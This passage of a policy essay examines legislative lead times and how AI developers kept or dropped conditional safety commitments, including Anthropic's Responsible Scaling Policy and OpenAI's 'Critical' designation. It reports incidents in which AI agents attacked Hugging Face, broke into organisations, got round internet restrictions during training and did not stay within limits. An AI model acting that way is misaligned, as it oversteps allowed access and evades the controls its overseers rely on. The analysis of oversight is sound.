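The worked example shows how costly an accidental expiry could be. A repealable standard adopted now costs 15.4 and a permanent one costs 20. Suppose a sunset clause makes repeal automatic after good news, but there is a chance *q* that legislators also let the standard expire when they should have kept it. There are two ways this can happen. Research may have shown that the systems are dangerous, or it may have settled nothing. The expected cost of the standard with a sunset clause is then

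15.4 + *q* × [½ × 0.08 × (500 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 10)] = 15.4 + 34.6*q*

This is less than 20 only if *q* is below about 13%. The figure is 17.7 for an ordinary rule that legislators have an even chance of repealing, and the sunset clause is better than that only if *q* is below about 7%. A divided Congress could easily fail to renew a law more often than that, so a sunset clause is riskier than it seems when the danger is catastrophic.

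Legislators can reduce the risk by making only the uncertain parts expire. A technical test could lapse after three years while the duties to allow inspections and report incidents continued. Legislators could also let the regulator extend the test for a year if Congress had not voted in time. The three-year override of state laws that Fiefia criticised also has an end date, but its expiry would end protection from state rules.

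### Counting back from the date a rule is needed

The following table subtracts the lead times above from January 2028 to show when legislators would have had to start a rule that must apply by then.

| Example | Counted from | Applied or due | Lead time | Start for January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images | Council's position, March 2026 | December 2026 | 9 months | April 2027 |
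| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | March 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | February 2026 |
| NIH's DNA guidelines | Berg's letter, July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months | February 2026 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | June 2021 |

The table makes lawmaking look faster than it is because it leaves out bills that never passed. Three of the five start dates came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a fourth came before the EU finished its Act.

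The lead times are all longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. If legislators started work on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, a rule that took nine months would arrive two to five months after open-weight models had caught up, and one that took 23 months would arrive 16 to 19 months after.

A regulator that already had the legal power could write rules in time. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for this, which is shorter than the measured lag, although American agencies often miss such deadlines. Passing the statute is the slow part, and it would have to be done before the dangerous model appeared.

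Governments can also hire inspectors and commission technical standards while the legislature is still debating the bill, as the EU did in 2023. Some of that work will be wasted if the bill changes, and all of it if research shows that the danger is small. But a government that waits for the evidence before starting this work adds the whole lead time to its delay.

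## What developers did when postponed safeguards fell due

While legislatures spent two years or more on their rules, AI companies were already promising safeguards that would take effect once a model reached dangerous capabilities. They often put off working out the details until such models were close. Some of those promises have since fallen due.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how most of these frameworks work. A company lists threats, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. It tests its models during development and, as they approach a threshold, adds protections against misuse and theft. In some frameworks, the company also promises to stop if the protections aren't ready.

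Twenty companies had agreed to publish a framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. All twelve explained how they might update their frameworks.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to become outdated.

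Anthropic made two slightly different promises about when it would define ASL-4. In the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The policy's list of commitments was more specific and set an earlier deadline, with Anthropic promising to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

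*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an early advocate of such policies, argued that they could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation.

### What was ready when ASL-3 arrived

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not yet established that the model needed these protections but applied them anyway. They included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material about weapons.

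Anthropic's work to make its models resistant to jailbreaks is the best evidence that a company will keep a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant without something very like its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that the work needed help from many teams busy with other priorities, and that a public goal got them to cooperate. He has an interest in defending the policy, but he is frank in the same post about where it failed.

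Anthropic did not keep its promise about the ASL-4 tests. In March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Opus 4, it dropped the commitment to define each level's tests in advance. It explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels, so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

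Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change on the day of the release. Anthropic replied, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The March revision described two capabilities that would require stronger safeguards: substantial help for a state weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. But as Obsolete pointed out, the company had also promised detailed tests for warning signs, and the policy did not contain them.

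Anthropic also narrowed its security standard eight days before the release. The standard had excluded only thefts by highly sophisticated employees working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that protecting against them would not much reduce the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the stricter reading was right, Anthropic could meet the deadline only by lowering the standard.

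Some of the other failures were minor. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company judged that neither failure had created much risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. The longer interval may have allowed better tests, but Anthropic itself decided whether it had broken its rule and what the new rule should be.

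### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund list the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It had planned to protect more dangerous models against theft by states, but it turned this plan into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead and removed all references to the ASL-4 standards, which it had never clearly defined.

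Anthropic's old policy required it to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

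Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document. It writes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also sets itself public but non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, and slow laboratory trials hadn't settled the matter. Second, it blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the highest security standards alone.

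Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason for changing its mind, because the company learned about that from experience.

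Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Both conditions are hard to meet. A single competitor that has such a model but lacks strong measures could release Anthropic from the second commitment. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four had them would be only 24%.

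### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it had. Some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The 2023 text only partly supports him, because it made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic extended the exception to ordinary competitors in October 2024. It could then lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quotes an earlier description of such policies as promising to delay development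 "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as applying only if everyone else delayed too. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Anthropic could have kept the policy and used the exception when necessary. Karnofsky feared that nobody would react if it did, and that other companies would learn they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly before the need arose. Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively but came to a similar view. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

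They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it was costly, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk but defended a release would attract much less attention. They also suggest low-cost commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if the company believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's call for binding tests four months later was a step in that direction, although the company's draft bill in October was much weaker.

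### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework distinguishes two levels of danger. According to METR, a "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it, even if it plans no release. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

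On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

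OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. This was consistent with its framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. But the duty to protect a Critical model begins during development, and outsiders cannot tell when Astra first became that capable. If it did so weeks before 7 August, the stricter controls came late. The framework's word "sufficiently" also leaves so much room for judgment that it could have justified keeping Astra inside the company for months.

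### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September, companies stopped some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Until 28 August, it also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, the company said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

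OpenAI stopped more work in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

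These decisions count against the view that companies will never give up anything important for safety. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow development significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. Seven months later, OpenAI held back a flagship product. His prediction may still be right, because these pauses followed embarrassing incidents and worrying tests rather than a clear trigger in a published policy. The ones whose length is known also lasted only weeks.

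Anthropic also paused some work after removing its general promise to pause. It had noted in April that it was still free to pause. A short pause therefore did not require a written promise, and the incidents seem to have mattered more. But a pause prompted by an incident could come too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. September's events also suggest that OpenAI's summer controls had not been good enough, so the later pause is evidence of an earlier failure as well as of restraint.

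### Why a promise weakens when it falls due

A company can make a promise sincerely and later have good commercial reasons to break it. Suppose a promise to pause is worth 5 to a company because it attracts staff and reassures legislators. Pausing would cost 20, and the company sees a 20% chance that it will ever have to do so. The expected cost is 4, so the promise is worth making.

If the pause falls due, the company has already had most of the benefit of promising it. It would now lose the full 20 by keeping the promise, but perhaps 8, in lost trust, by breaking it. The company will be tempted to break it, even though it considered this situation possible from the start.

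Much of the cost comes from competition. If all its rivals paused too, the company would lose few customers, and the cost might fall from 20 to 6. At that cost, it would keep its promise. Anthropic's new conditional commitments follow this logic. The company cited "heightened competition" when it dropped its old commitment, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

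Investment makes pausing more expensive over time, because a company that has borrowed to build data centres must keep paying for them while they stand idle. Anthropic foresaw this in 2023, when it promised to plan its finances for a pause. By May 2025, its list of governance commitments still included procedures for pausing training, but not the financial plan.

A broken promise is harder to detect when measurements are unclear. If nobody can show that a model has crossed the threshold, the harm from lost trust might be 3 instead of 8, and the company might then carry on even if the harm from pausing were only 6. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove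 the pressure.

A legal penalty would help with the first two problems. In the example, a fine of 15 raises the cost of breaking the promise to 23, so the company pauses even if its rivals do not. But if a regulator could prove a breach only half the time, the expected fine would be 7.5, and breaking the promise would again be cheaper than pausing. A law with a vague threshold could therefore fail in much the same way as a voluntary policy.

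### Which commitments companies kept

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are "ambitious but achievable". The following table compares the record with that idea and with another possible explanation, that the outcome depended on whether the company had spelled out in advance what it would do.

| Commitment | Spelled out in advance? | Achievable without a long delay? | Outcome |
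|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse | Mostly | Yes | In force from May 2025 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security | Yes, but staff disagreed about its meaning | Only on the weaker reading | In force after Anthropic narrowed it |
| Anthropic's tests every three months | Yes | Yes, though at some cost in quality | One round late, then every six months |
| Anthropic's early definition of ASL-4 tests | No | Probably | Dropped in March 2025 |
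| Anthropic's ASL-4 safeguards | No | Not by one company, according to Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's pause if safeguards lagged | Yes, but with an unclear trigger | No | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | Only the aim | Partly | Access limits, then a pause after new incidents |

Achievability explains fairly well which goals Anthropic met. It met the one it could reach with better classifiers and dropped those that might have stopped its business for years. The ASL-4 tests are an exception, because writing them would probably not have required a long pause, but they had no fixed deadline and nobody outside the company could insist on them.

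A company that promises only what it expects to achieve will have a good record but may still be unprepared for the worst dangers. By April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a research project is much easier than protecting a model's weights from a foreign state.

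The sample is also tiny, and six of the seven commitments come from one company, whose decisions affect one another. It is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. If six commitments were kept or dropped at random, a single yes-or-no feature would match all six outcomes one time in 64, but someone who tried ten unrelated features would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that matched all six. The other companies' frameworks could provide a better test if outsiders recorded now what each company has promised.

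### What an outside audit would add

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outsiders to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since late April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

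An auditor with access to internal records could establish when a company first doubted that a model was below a threshold, and what the company did next. For Astra, the auditor would learn whether the controls were in place during development or only after OpenAI's announcement. The auditor could also establish why OpenAI paused in September, since press reports differ on the reason.

An auditor could also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the judgement that companies are under most pressure to get wrong. Anthropic responded to that pressure by removing the consequence of crossing a threshold, but it could instead have let someone else make the decision. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The auditor would need to not depend on the company's approval, which is doubtful under the White House Accord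 because each company hires its own auditor.

Auditors also need to know which version of a safety commitment to check. A company that weakens a commitment a week before a release can pass an audit against the new version. A law could prevent this by requiring six months' notice before a company weakens a commitment, unless an outside reviewer agrees the change would improve safety. Under such a law, Anthropic could not have relied on either of its spring 2025 changes when it released Opus 4, unless a reviewer had approved them. Its older threshold for automated research would have stayed in force until August 2026.
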